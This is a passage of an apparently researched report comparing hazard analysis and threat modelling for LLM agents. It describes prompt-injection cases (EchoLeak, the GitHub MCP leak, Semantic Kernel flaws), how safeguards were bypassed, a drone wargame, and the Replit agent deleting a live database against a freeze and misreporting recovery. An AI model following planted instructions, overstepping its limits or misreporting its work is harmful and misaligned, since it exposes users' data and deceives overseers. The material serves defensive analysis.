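| Average rating | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection (higher means harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap comes from the procedure, because the team kept the higher risk priority number when two models suggested the same failure but scored it differently. Even so, a worksheet with an average so close to the threshold would probably make many minor failures look urgent.

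The 79 additions show that models can find failures that experts missed. But the team removed every suggestion that the earlier analyses already contained, so the results don't show how many of the 290 known failure modes the models would have found on their own, or whether a model could replace the experts.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, had models draft automotive worksheets from architecture diagrams and compared the drafts with expert-validated answers. The models extracted signals and categorised components with 92 percent accuracy, but these tasks involve reading a diagram, which is easier than working out what could go wrong. The models' ratings for severity, occurrence and detection were 70 to 90 percent accurate. Poor diagrams made the output much worse, and the models could not reliably propose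 new ways to detect a failure.

Finding failures in existing text is also easier. In *AI-driven FMEA*, El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues had models extract failure modes from 100 reviews in which people had already described what was wrong with their cars, then compared the results with those of two experts. The best model, GPT-4, agreed substantially with the experts on 91 reviews, but a language model scored the agreement.

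A team can estimate how many unsafe control actions its draft misses by having a person and a model list them separately. Suppose the person finds 15, the model finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The model has found 12 of the person's 15, or 80 percent. If the two lists are independent, the model's 20 should also be about 80 percent of the total, which would then be about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because a person and a model who read the same description are likely to overlook the same things.

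### The drafting tool's own disturbances

A drafting tool is itself a language-model application with its own unsafe states, because it reads text and produces an analysis that engineers act on. Suppose the support agent's team gives it the design documents and an outside supplier's manual for the mail tool. The manual includes an instruction to leave the mail tool out of the analysis because it is already certified. If the model follows this instruction, it will omit send_mail from the control structure, and the analysis will probably miss the data leak.

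Tetteh and colleagues found this hazard in their own tool. They tell the model to treat the system description as data and to report any instructions in it. The tool also records a digital fingerprint of the description to detect later changes. But the model may not do as it is told, and the fingerprint can't detect an instruction planted before it was recorded.

A check outside the model would be more reliable. The support agent's code lists the tools the model can call, and a short program can compare that list with the commands in the draft. This would detect the missing send_mail command but not a missing human approver, who isn't in the list of tools. A person should therefore draw the control structure, as in the workflow of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, before a program creates the slots.

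The draft can also leak, which matters because it describes the application's weak points. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built can email its report. If the supplier's manual is in the context, all three conditions given earlier for a data leak would hold: untrusted text, private data and an outward channel. The team could remove the outward channel by running the model on the company's own machines and letting the tool save its report only to an internal folder.

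Other disturbances need no attacker:

| Disturbance | Effect on the draft | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The description is out of date | A new tool has no slots | Compare the draft with the list of tools in the code |
| The model's answer is cut off | An unanswered slot reads "not applicable" | Run every failed slot again |
| The provider changes the model | The draft gets longer or shorter for no visible reason | Repeat the draft for a system whose unsafe actions people have already listed |
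| The reviewer tires after a hundred rows | Wrong entries get through | Add a few known errors and count how many the reviewer finds |

The known errors should include false entries of "not applicable". A reviewer can see that a badly worded unsafe action is wrong, but has to think through the command again to notice that an empty slot should have been filled.

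## What published analyses find, checked against real incidents

A team reviewing a draft hazard analysis can compare it with published analyses of similar systems and with past incidents. Most of the published analyses cover proposed or invented systems, so they can't show which of the listed hazards occur in practice. Past incidents provide that evidence, at least for the hazards that become public.

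### Assistants that answer questions from documents

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) applied STPA to an assistant that would answer questions about planning orders for military operations, which can run to more than 100 pages. The assistant searches the orders for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation.

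The analysis illustrates the method with one loss, a planning decision based on faulty information. The unsafe state is a wrong answer from the assistant. The causes lie in the search or in the model, and the proposed constraints concern how staff select the documents, test the system and retrain it. Of the 17 unsafe control actions in the full list, 11 concern the search components and the language model. The other six include unauthorised access and a person failing to oversee the output.

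Schulker then compared this list with published measurements for language models. Some kinds of measurement had no bearing on the losses. He found no useful measure of the actions that matter most to security, such as the model giving out information it should not share. Simulated attacks such as those in AgentDojo have since filled part of that gap.

Many of his entries omit the situation that makes an action unsafe. For example, "Retrieval agent provides records too late" gives no deadline, so a developer would have to choose one before testing anything.

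In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) present MITRE's work for a US Department of Defense testing office. They cite Schulker's work and address a practical problem with it. Even experts find listing hazards from a blank page slow and difficult, and long lists overwhelm the managers who must set priorities. They therefore drew a general model of RAG-LLM assistants, in which a person enters a query, the application generates an output, the person acts on it, and harm may follow.

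From this model they derived six scenarios for other teams to adapt. They tried them on a fictional intelligence-analysis task, where AI specialists would rate the technical risk and users would rate the severity:

| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects poor output | High | High |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
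| The user can't correct poor output | Low | High |
| Somebody uses the system for an unauthorised purpose | Low | Moderate |
| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

Each scenario comes with tests for different levels of access. To check whether poor output goes undetected, for example, a team can watch users work with the whole system, score the answers for correctness, or score the retrieved passages for relevance. The first two need no access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model can use them. The presentation reports no test results, so the six scenarios are an untested starting point.

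Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to language models in safety-critical work and also found risks in both the tool's behaviour and people's interaction with it. They call for empirical research on whether their remedies, such as validation and training for engineers, work.

### Late information and groups of agents

Harguess (2025) presented a decision-support system in *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. The system combines text-generating models with predictive models. Its control structure includes the users, data flows, models and the feedback between them.

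Harguess lists three unsafe control actions: outputs that bypass validation, feedback that arrives late when time is short, and interface faults that erode the operator's trust. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the last two are causes of unsafe control actions. The distinction matters because a team that records only "late feedback" hasn't identified which command goes wrong, so it can't write a constraint for that command. Harguess recommends a person who monitors the system and can intervene, limits on what the system may do, and better feedback to operators. The talk's abstract presents these as ways to reduce the remaining risk but doesn't include a measurement of the reduction.

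*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, from the Gradient Institute in Australia, covers organisations that run several agents under common control. It uses neither STPA nor FMEA. Drawing on published research, it describes six failure modes:

- One agent makes an error, and the agents that depend on it build on the error.
- Agents misunderstand each other's messages.
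- Agents built on the same model all fail on the same input.
- Agents agree with a mistaken colleague instead of correcting it.
- An agent misjudges what another agent knows or will do.
- Agents pursue separate targets that conflict.

In one invented example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent rise in demand for old game consoles. A second agent orders enough stock to meet that demand at current prices, while a third raises prices by 250 percent. Customers stop buying just as the stock arrives. Each agent carries out its own task, and none has to coordinate with the others before acting.

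A safeguard can also fail together with the agent it checks if both use the same model. As an invented example, suppose the support agent's model makes a certain kind of mistake in 10 percent of replies, and a classifier normally misses 10 percent of such mistakes. If the two fail independently, 1 percent of replies go out with the mistake. If the classifier uses the same model and misses every mistake the agent makes, 10 percent do. A real pair would probably fall somewhere in between.

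The report excludes hostile agents from outside the organisation and does not rate severity or propose a treatment for each failure. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and only gradually exposing real operations to the agents.

### Five recurring findings

Eight analyses can be compared. Four are by Schulker, Charnetzki and Pomales, Harguess, and the Gradient Institute. The other four appeared in earlier sections: the analyses of the calendar agent and the healthcare assistant, MATRA's study of OpenClaw, and the drone-swarm wargame by Walsh and colleagues. The comparison leaves out Zafar and colleagues because their abstract describes the risks too broadly to match them to particular findings. The count below includes an analysis only if it describes the problem or remedy in its own system or examples.

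| Finding | Analyses that support it | Count out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur without an attacker | Schulker; Charnetzki and Pomales; Harguess; *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*; calendar agent; MATRA | 6 |
| Information or feedback is missing or late | Schulker; Charnetzki and Pomales; Harguess; *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*; wargame | 5 |
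| People who check or approve can't see what matters | Charnetzki and Pomales; Harguess; calendar agent; wargame | 4 |
| Harmless tools or agents combine badly | *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*; calendar agent; MATRA | 3 |
| Safeguards outside the model matter more than filters on its input | Calendar agent; MATRA | 2 |

Some of these placements are debatable. In the wargame, for instance, the operator receives the important alert but can't find it among the others.

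The eight analyses are not independent either. Schulker also worked on the wargame, and Charnetzki and Pomales built on his earlier study. The methods also influence the results. STPA requires the analyst to examine every feedback path, so it tends to find missing feedback. The healthcare study assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy, so it was unlikely to find a loss caused by an invented medical fact.

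The finding about safeguards has the least support, although much of the advice on securing agents depends on it. The healthcare study gave input cleaning considerable credit, but its scoring method would have given the same credit to a filter that hardly worked. The incidents provide more direct evidence about safeguards.

### Four incidents

Of the four cases below, only the Replit case has public reports of damage to a user's live data. The reports on the other three describe a flaw or a demonstration.

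| Case | Disturbance | Unsafe state | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An outsider's email contains planted instructions | The context holds the email and internal files while the answer can send data out | An answer based on internal files must not trigger a request to an outside server, even through another service |
| GitHub agent, 2025 | A public bug report contains planted instructions | The agent has read private data and can publish text | A run that has read a private repository must not write to a public one |
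| Replit agent, 2025 | Database queries return nothing during development | A development session has deleted live data | A development session must not change the live database |
| Semantic Kernel, 2026 | Planted text reaches the agent | Outside text can run as code or choose where the server writes files | The application must not execute such text or let the model call functions that write files on the server |

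### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw that let an outsider obtain internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, the application could retrieve the outsider's email together with internal files. The answer could then include an image whose web address contained internal data, and the chat window sent the data out when it loaded the image. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers' own account, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation".

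*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that failed. A classifier missed the instructions planted in the email. A filter that removed outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from any address on request.

The classifier filtered the model's input, but the other two safeguards were outside the model and checked its output. Their failure narrows the finding in the last row of the count. A safeguard outside the model helps only if it enforces the right constraint on every route. The link filter checked for known forms of forbidden text, so other forms could get through. The address list covered the first destination but not any address to which that destination might forward the request. A chat window that loaded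 no remote images would have closed this automatic route, but users would have lost some useful pictures.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a "hard separation" between outside and internal text. Their example puts tags around the outside text and instructs the model not to follow commands inside them. The model may not follow that instruction, so the tags do not guarantee separation. They also recommend restricting access according to where each piece of text came from, which would not depend on the model following the instruction.

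Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anybody had used it against customers. The entry by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. Willison's note, which has the same title as Ravia's article, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

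### Private data from GitHub

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file a bug report in a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what can happen when an agent with access to a user's whole account reads such a report.

The researchers set up public and private repositories for a demonstration, then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open bug reports in the public one. One report contained planted instructions. The agent read the user's private repositories and then published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

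heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstrated attack exploited no bug in the server connecting the agent to GitHub. The server could open the private repositories because it accessed GitHub through the user's own account. A support agent whose login opens every customer's booking has the same weakness.

The desktop application in the demonstration asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, though it gives no figure. A user who read each request might have noticed the agent opening a private repository to answer a question about a public one. The case only partly supports the finding about approvers, because the user could have seen the relevant information but may already have stopped reading the requests.

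Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. If a session starts with the public repository, private data never enters the context. The rule also blocks legitimate tasks, such as copying a fix from one project to another. It depends on a complete list of the tool calls that access repositories. If the list omitted a search across all repositories, an agent could use that search to bypass the rule.

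Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, describes ordinary permissions as too rigid, but a login restricted to the public repository would have prevented this leak. The company also reports that many ready-made injection detectors missed the attack, which supports restricting access rather than relying on a filter.

### The deleted Replit database

Replit's agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, although nobody had attacked the agent, it deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community whose founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

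Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the model's context, and no program enforced it. The agent's development sessions also used the live application's database, which the users had not expected. After some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

SaaStr's explanation of the trigger is the least certain part of the account, because it concerns why a model chose an action. Whatever the trigger was, the missing constraint was separation between the databases. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

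The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. So the agent's process model lacked the facts needed for recovery, and Lemkin was relying on the agent for advice about the damage. A restore button that worked without the agent, and a screen showing which backups existed, would have given him independent feedback.

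Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company had started separating development and live databases automatically. According to Replit's documentation, the two have run on different infrastructure since December 2025. The company also announced better recovery tools and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr points out that the planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze during normal work. Enforcing one would require a program that rejects every change until somebody lifts the freeze.

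### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for connecting language models to a program's functions. The first of its two 2026 flaws was a programming error in the Python version, which passed text that an attacker could control to a function that executes text as code, according to PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)*. One retrieved document could be enough to start a program on the machine running the agent.

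The second flaw let the model call a file-download method as a tool. According to Wiz, an attacker who manipulated the model could use this method to write files anywhere on the server that the application could reach, and might take control by overwriting a program or startup script.

The second flaw could leave a gap in an STPA table, because a team that did not know that the model could call the file method would not list it as a command. Comparing the table with the tools in the team's own code might not reveal the gap if the framework had added the method. The team should compare the table with the list of tools that the running application sends to the model.

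The code-execution flaw calls for ordinary security review, since reviewers already know to look for places where a program runs outside text as code. The software around a model also needs protection, because an attacker who takes over the server may be able to switch off a gate running on it.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Semantic-Kernel package* (2026) lists a fixed version for that flaw, which blocks dangerous names in search filters. The fix works only if the list of blocked names is complete. For the file method, Wiz reports that Microsoft turned off uploads by default. This should stop the attack however it is worded, provided the team leaves uploads off.

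PointGuard AI rates the severity of the code-execution flaw at 9.8 out of 10, while the official record, CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), rates it at 10. The record appeared on 19 February, eleven weeks before Microsoft's May account of both flaws. A team that waited for Microsoft's account would have run the vulnerable version for those eleven weeks, even though this one was already public.

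### Hindsight

Fitting an incident to an STPA table afterwards doesn't show that the table would have led anyone to prevent it. The missing constraints in the table of incidents were easy to write because the reports had already explained what went wrong. Before EchoLeak, an analyst would have had to consider images, links, attachments and many other routes, and decide which to address.

In January 2024, Schulker's list included a language model providing information "that it is not intended to share". This describes both EchoLeak and the GitHub leak, which became public well over a year later. It also describes almost any other leak from an assistant, and it would not have led Microsoft's engineers to examine the Teams service.

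Charnetzki and Pomales published their six scenarios three months after EchoLeak was disclosed. The only attacker in the scenarios is a malicious user, whereas the EchoLeak attacker was an outsider and the user asked a harmless question. The incident therefore belongs in the last row of their table, which they rated low for both risk and severity in their fictional case. The accompanying questions cover sensitive topics, bias and whether users could infer facts about the system, but not who can add text to the documents. A team that used the ratings unchanged would have tested this scenario last.

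A match counts as evidence only if the incident could have failed to match. Suppose a careful analysis would include the specific constraint that EchoLeak lacked 60 percent of the time, and a careless one 20 percent of the time. Finding that constraint in an old analysis then triples the odds that the analysis was careful. If both kinds of analysis would always contain a general entry about leaks, finding that entry does not change those odds. The percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to any list.

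Long lists have a similar advantage. The first draft of the hiking-trail assistant's analysis listed 1,159 hazards, so almost any later incident would probably match at least one of them. The list would have helped the team only if they had picked out the right hazards and acted on them.

The choice of incidents also affects the comparison. Security researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work, so the share of cases with an attacker, three out of four, is little evidence of how common accidents are. Leaks that a constraint prevented would not appear among the incidents at all. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) also expect different analysts to reach different results. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they found that STPA and two related methods, STECA and FRAM, revealed complementary weaknesses in how AI developers control their own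 agents.

A fairer test would start with a dated analysis that nobody could change afterwards. The team would record each constraint, its priority and whether anybody had implemented it. When a similar system later had an incident, people who had not written the analysis would check whether any constraint, as worded, would have stopped it. They would also count the constraints that matched no incident and the time spent on them. For the support agent, "protect customer data" would be too vague to pass, but the gate's rule for H-1 could be tested because it specifies which send_mail calls the gate must block.

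## How hazard analysis and threat modelling compare

A team with a week to assess the support agent can't complete every analysis described so far, so it needs to know what each method provides. In the table below, STPA includes the questions about adversaries from STPA-Sec, and threat modelling means a data-flow diagram with STRIDE and attack trees.

| | STPA | FMEA | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
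| Starting question | Which losses must the company prevent, and which commands could lead to them? | How can each part fail? | What could an attacker do, and by which route? |
| Diagram | Control structure | List or block diagram of the parts | Data-flow diagram with trust boundaries |
| What counts as a finding | A command that is unsafe in a stated situation, and a scenario that explains it | A failure mode with its cause and effect | A threat to one element, or a path through an attack tree |
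| Accidents | Covered, even if every part works as designed | Covered if somebody lists the behaviour as a failure | Mostly outside STRIDE, though attack trees can include them |
| Attackers | Enter at the fourth step, as causes | Absent from the basic worksheet; FMVEA adds them | The starting point |
| Ranking | By the losses at stake, without likelihood | Action Priority or risk priority number | Likelihood and impact, or a CVSS score |
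| Effort | 20 cells for five commands, then scenarios for each unsafe action | One row and three ratings for each failure mode | 30 checks for the model, the gate and the three tools, then the stores and flows |

The 30 checks are STRIDE's six categories applied to each of five processes. STPA leaves out likelihood on purpose. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't focus on reliability, failures or how likely a risk is. The support agent's team could therefore use STPA to decide that leaking a booking is worse than misquoting the refund terms, but not to judge which is more likely.

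### Three problems

In the first problem, a customer's email contains a false notice that the company now refunds her fare, and the model issues the refund. An analyst modelling threats would find this almost at once, because anybody can email the company and the catalogues list prompt injection. An analyst using STPA would also find it, by looking for possible causes of an unsafe action already in the table, a refund that the company does not owe. The starting point may affect the choice of mitigation. An analyst who began with the email will probably think of filtering emails, whereas limiting total refunds is more likely to occur to one who began with the refund. An FMEA would include the notice only if the team already knew that a model can follow instructions in an email.

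In the second problem, the approver releases a 340-euro refund because the model's summary leaves out the cancellation date. STPA suits this case best because the approver is a controller in the diagram, so the analyst has to work out what feedback the approver needs and where it comes from. The FMEA worksheet also included the problem, but only because somebody had listed the approver's screen as a part. Threat modelling is the least likely to reveal it, because nobody is attacking and the summary travels between two elements inside the company's trust boundary, where analysts usually don't look. An analyst might still find it by imagining a dishonest customer who asks the model to omit the date.

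The third problem is a stolen API key, a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to a service. Suppose the support agent's tools use one key for both the booking system and the payment service, and a programmer accidentally publishes it with some code. A thief can then send requests to both services without going through the model or the gate. An analyst using threat modelling would readily find this problem, because they consider who could impersonate the application on each data flow.

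With STPA, the thief is easy to miss because he is not a controller in the diagram. The STPA-Sec question about injected commands covers a refund that the thief orders, but it doesn't lead the analyst to look for places where the key is stored. If the thief only reads bookings, the company suffers loss L-2 without entering any of the five unsafe states, since H-1 concerns messages to customers. In an FMEA, the key has not failed, because its function is to give access to whoever presents it. The earlier mitigation of limiting total refunds at the gate also does nothing against requests that bypass the gate, so the payment service needs to enforce the limit as well.

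### The 2026 wargame

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tried STPA-Sec against human opponents and reported the results in slides in March 2026. In their scenario, drones guard the perimeter of a military base. A single operator tells an AI agent what he wants, and the agent sends mission commands to the drones through a tool server. A computer-vision model analyses the sensor data, and the system alerts the operator to intruders.

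The defenders, called Blue, followed the usual steps of STPA-Sec. They listed losses and hazards, drew the control structure, identified unsafe control actions and looked for attacks that could cause them. They prioritized mitigations that would work against several attacks.

The attackers, called Red, used a modified form of the method. They chose the losses and hazards they wanted to cause. Their knowledge of Blue's system was incomplete, so they used a design procedure, which the slides attribute to Poh, to work out what any such system would have to do. They identified five responsibilities: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone stable on its route, and recognising what to report. All five existed in Blue's system. Red then looked for unsafe control actions and favoured attacks that would work however Blue had built the system.

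Both teams listed the same four losses. Blue put death and injury first and leaked information last, while Red put leaked information first, followed by failure to defend the base. The hazards they listed were also much the same, except that Blue missed "drone becomes uncontrollable". Walsh and colleagues had reason to expect this agreement, because hazards don't depend on how a system is built.

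The slides work through three attacks, all meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present:

| Red's attack | Blue's mitigation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly forces, for whom the system must not raise an alert | Machine-readable tags that identify friendly forces | The attack fails |
| Put patterns on the intruders that make the vision model overlook them | Special training for the model and processing of its input, both under consideration | Somebody has to test it |
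| Create ambiguous signals that draw the drone away from its route | None | The attack succeeds |

Red proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to Blue's system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least in part.

So a team that followed the method to the end still missed about half of what its opponents thought of. In at least the third attack above, the gap was in the fourth step. An analyst can write down "issues no alert when an unidentified person is present" without thinking of a decoy. This fits the earlier objection that STPA-Sec under-describes attackers, but it doesn't contradict Leveson and Thomas's claim about the four ways a command can be unsafe.

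The figures are less informative about how complete another team's analysis would be. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample, Blue could have anticipated anywhere from about 28 to 68 percent of all possible attacks. But Red chose the attacks using the same theory as Blue, so both lists could be missing attacks that are hard to find with that theory, in which case the true share would be lower.

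The slides also don't report how many of the 10 successful attacks Blue had anticipated, so it is unclear whether Blue's main problem was weak defences or an incomplete list of attacks. The outcomes seem to be judgements made without flying any drones, since the second attack ended with a call for practical testing.

The exercise can't show whether STPA-Sec is better or worse than threat modelling, because no team used threat modelling. Defenders working from a catalogue of attacks might have anticipated five of the 21, or 15 of them. Walsh and colleagues also conclude that the method leads attackers to consider the whole system instead of the AI model alone. Red's list is consistent with this, since it includes fine wires to bring down drones, drained batteries and radio jamming as well as prompt injection. But a Red team without the method might also have thought of jamming, and the slides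 don't describe such a team.

### Comparisons on other systems

Several studies have applied two or more of the methods to one system. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2014), students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) compared two of the security methods with CORAS, which represents threats and risks in diagrams. The study closest to language-model applications is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which examined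 software that generates images from text.

| Study | System | Who did the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A controlled experiment* | Train doors, anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision warning | 21 students in three groups | STPA produced 44 percent of the safety requirements, FMEA 33 percent, fault trees 23 percent |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Collision avoidance in cars | One researcher for each method | 22 hazards with STPA, 21 with FMEA, 30 distinct |
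| Sahay and colleagues | Ballast control on a ship | The researchers themselves | 17 unsafe control actions for one command; 18 STRIDE threats to three components |
| Rismani and colleagues | Three stages of an image generator's development and use | Mainly one researcher | 47 unsafe control actions with STPA, 47 failure modes with FMEA |

The student experiment is the only one of the four with randomly assigned groups. Each group used every technique once, on a different system each time, so every average in the table comes from three group reports. These averages are for "recall", defined as the share of all reported requirements that a technique identified. But they add up to exactly 1, which suggests that a requirement found with two techniques was counted twice in the total. If so, the averages compare how many requirements each technique identified but don't show how many were identified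 by more than one.

The groups took 23 percent longer with STPA than with FMEA (116 minutes compared with 94) but produced about 36 percent more requirements, so they spent less time on each requirement. The systems were all physical and the students weren't looking for attacks, so the experiment provides little evidence for choosing between STPA and STRIDE.

Sulaman and colleagues, who give the best view of the overlap, count 13 hazards found with both STPA and FMEA, nine with only STPA and eight with only FMEA. However, two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards had a match. By either count, a team using only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards. The overlap also suggests that both methods missed some hazards. The calculation used earlier to estimate the total when a person and a model draft separately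 gives about 36 to 38 here. The true total is probably higher, because both analysts worked from the same documents.

Only the FMEA included an attacker, one who pretends to be a measuring device. This is the reverse of what one might expect, and it may reflect the analyst more than the method, since only one analyst applied each method. The attack received a risk priority number of 15 out of a possible 125 because the analyst rated its occurrence as very low. Sulaman and colleagues say that these numbers can be misleading and give this one as an example. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to how little the system involves people, so the finding offers little reassurance to a team whose safeguards include a human approver.

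The paper concludes that the two methods deliver similar results overall, although STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages. It also notes that earlier comparisons favouring STPA over methods such as FMEA came from people involved in developing STPA. The paper's less favourable result therefore deserves some weight, even though it comes from a single system.

The raw count in the ship study is misleading because several of the 17 unsafe control actions, such as the engine controller being "compromised because of external hacker", are causes by Leveson and Thomas's definition. The gaps that Sahay and colleagues describe are more useful than the count. With STPA-Sec, they could record that an attacker might control the engine controller, but not how the attacker would get in. With STRIDE, they could list ways in, but not safety risks such as a component breaking down. None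 of the three methods led them to consider the attacker's skill or how easy each component is to exploit.

The risk ratings for the ship don't carry over to the support agent. Information disclosure is rated a low risk for all three ship components, because an attacker gains little from reading the water level and doesn't disturb the ship by doing so. For an application that holds customers' bookings, disclosure would be among the highest risks.

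An older comparison had similar results. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), Wei and Madnick analysed software updates for cars with both STPA-Sec and CHASSIS, a method for analysing safety and security together. They identified more hazards with STPA-Sec but found CHASSIS better for following information through its life cycle.

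### FMEA and STPA on an image generator

Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate image generators. They then applied FMEA and STPA to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and using the product to plan a film. They didn't need detailed knowledge of the model itself, so a team that uses another company's model may be able to apply these methods too.

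| Stage | FMEA failure modes | STPA unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

The totals were equal, but some of the problems the methods found were different. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so the model would never learn them. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, because an FMEA that goes through the steps of data preparation doesn't cover late messages from other departments. In one such problem, the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements send them to the product team too late for it to build the filters. In another, the product team never sees the results of the filter on finished images.

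The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so the six analyses took roughly 60 to 72 hours. Because the same person led the work on both methods, ideas from one analysis could have carried over to the other. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

This is the best evidence here that both methods can work on generative AI, but it doesn't cover attackers or a model that pays out money. It is also unclear how many developers use either method in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by Rismani and others found that both could help in principle but did not settle this question.

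### The case for each side

Threat modellers can point out that attackers reuse what has worked before. A catalogue of known attacks lets a small team learn from many others, and it includes tricks the team would never think of. In EchoLeak, the attacker got data out through an image that loaded automatically. An STPA analyst would have drawn Copilot's answer as one arrow to the user, which doesn't show that displaying the answer can send data elsewhere. Somebody who knew the published attacks on other assistants would have checked for images.

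Supporters of threat modelling can also point to its ranking methods and tools. A company's security staff already draw data-flow diagrams and assign CVSS scores. If a hazard analysis lists 15 unsafe control actions and assumes each happens in the worst case, a manager can't tell from the list which one to pay to fix this month.

The strongest argument for hazard analysis is that it covers both harm that involves no attacker and attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. No attacker was involved in the deletion of the Replit database, so a list of attack techniques would not have led anyone to identify that risk. A constraint on the result, such as the limit on total refunds, can also remain useful after attack techniques change.

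Hazard analysis also treats safeguards and people as possible sources of harm. In a threat model, the gate is a defence and blocking more looks safer, but in the STPA table a block can itself cause H-3.

### Is the contrast overstated?

Much of the contrast between hazard analysis and threat modelling depends on comparing STPA with plain STRIDE. Van hamme and colleagues start with what the company must not lose, as STPA does, and they want teams to assess accidents as rigorously as attacks when an agent can act on its own. CORAS counts non-malicious causes, such as untrained crew members and poor maintenance, as threats.

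*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compares ordinary STRIDE with a version called eSTRIDE. Analysts using ordinary STRIDE list threats and rank them afterwards, while those using eSTRIDE first analyse the assets and concentrate on the critical parts of the design, so they should not need a separate ranking at the end. Safety engineers, in turn, have extended hazard analysis to security with STPA-Sec and FMVEA, and the attackers in the wargame used a hazard analysis.

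The two methods still lead the analyst to examine different things. If the support agent's team used MATRA for wrong refunds, it could include an accidental path in which the model misses the cancellation deadline and the approver releases the payment. The team would probably treat the approver as an existing control and estimate how often such a control works. MATRA does not require the team to examine what the approver can see. In STPA, the analyst diagrams the feedback the approver receives, then looks for ways it could be missing, late or misleading.

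Conversely, an analyst using STPA-Sec could find the stolen key by asking how somebody might inject a refund command, but would need to know that programmers publish keys by mistake and that thieves search for them. A catalogue can supply that knowledge. The methods therefore differ more in how much they help the analyst with accidents and attacks than in whether they allow for them.

### Combining the methods

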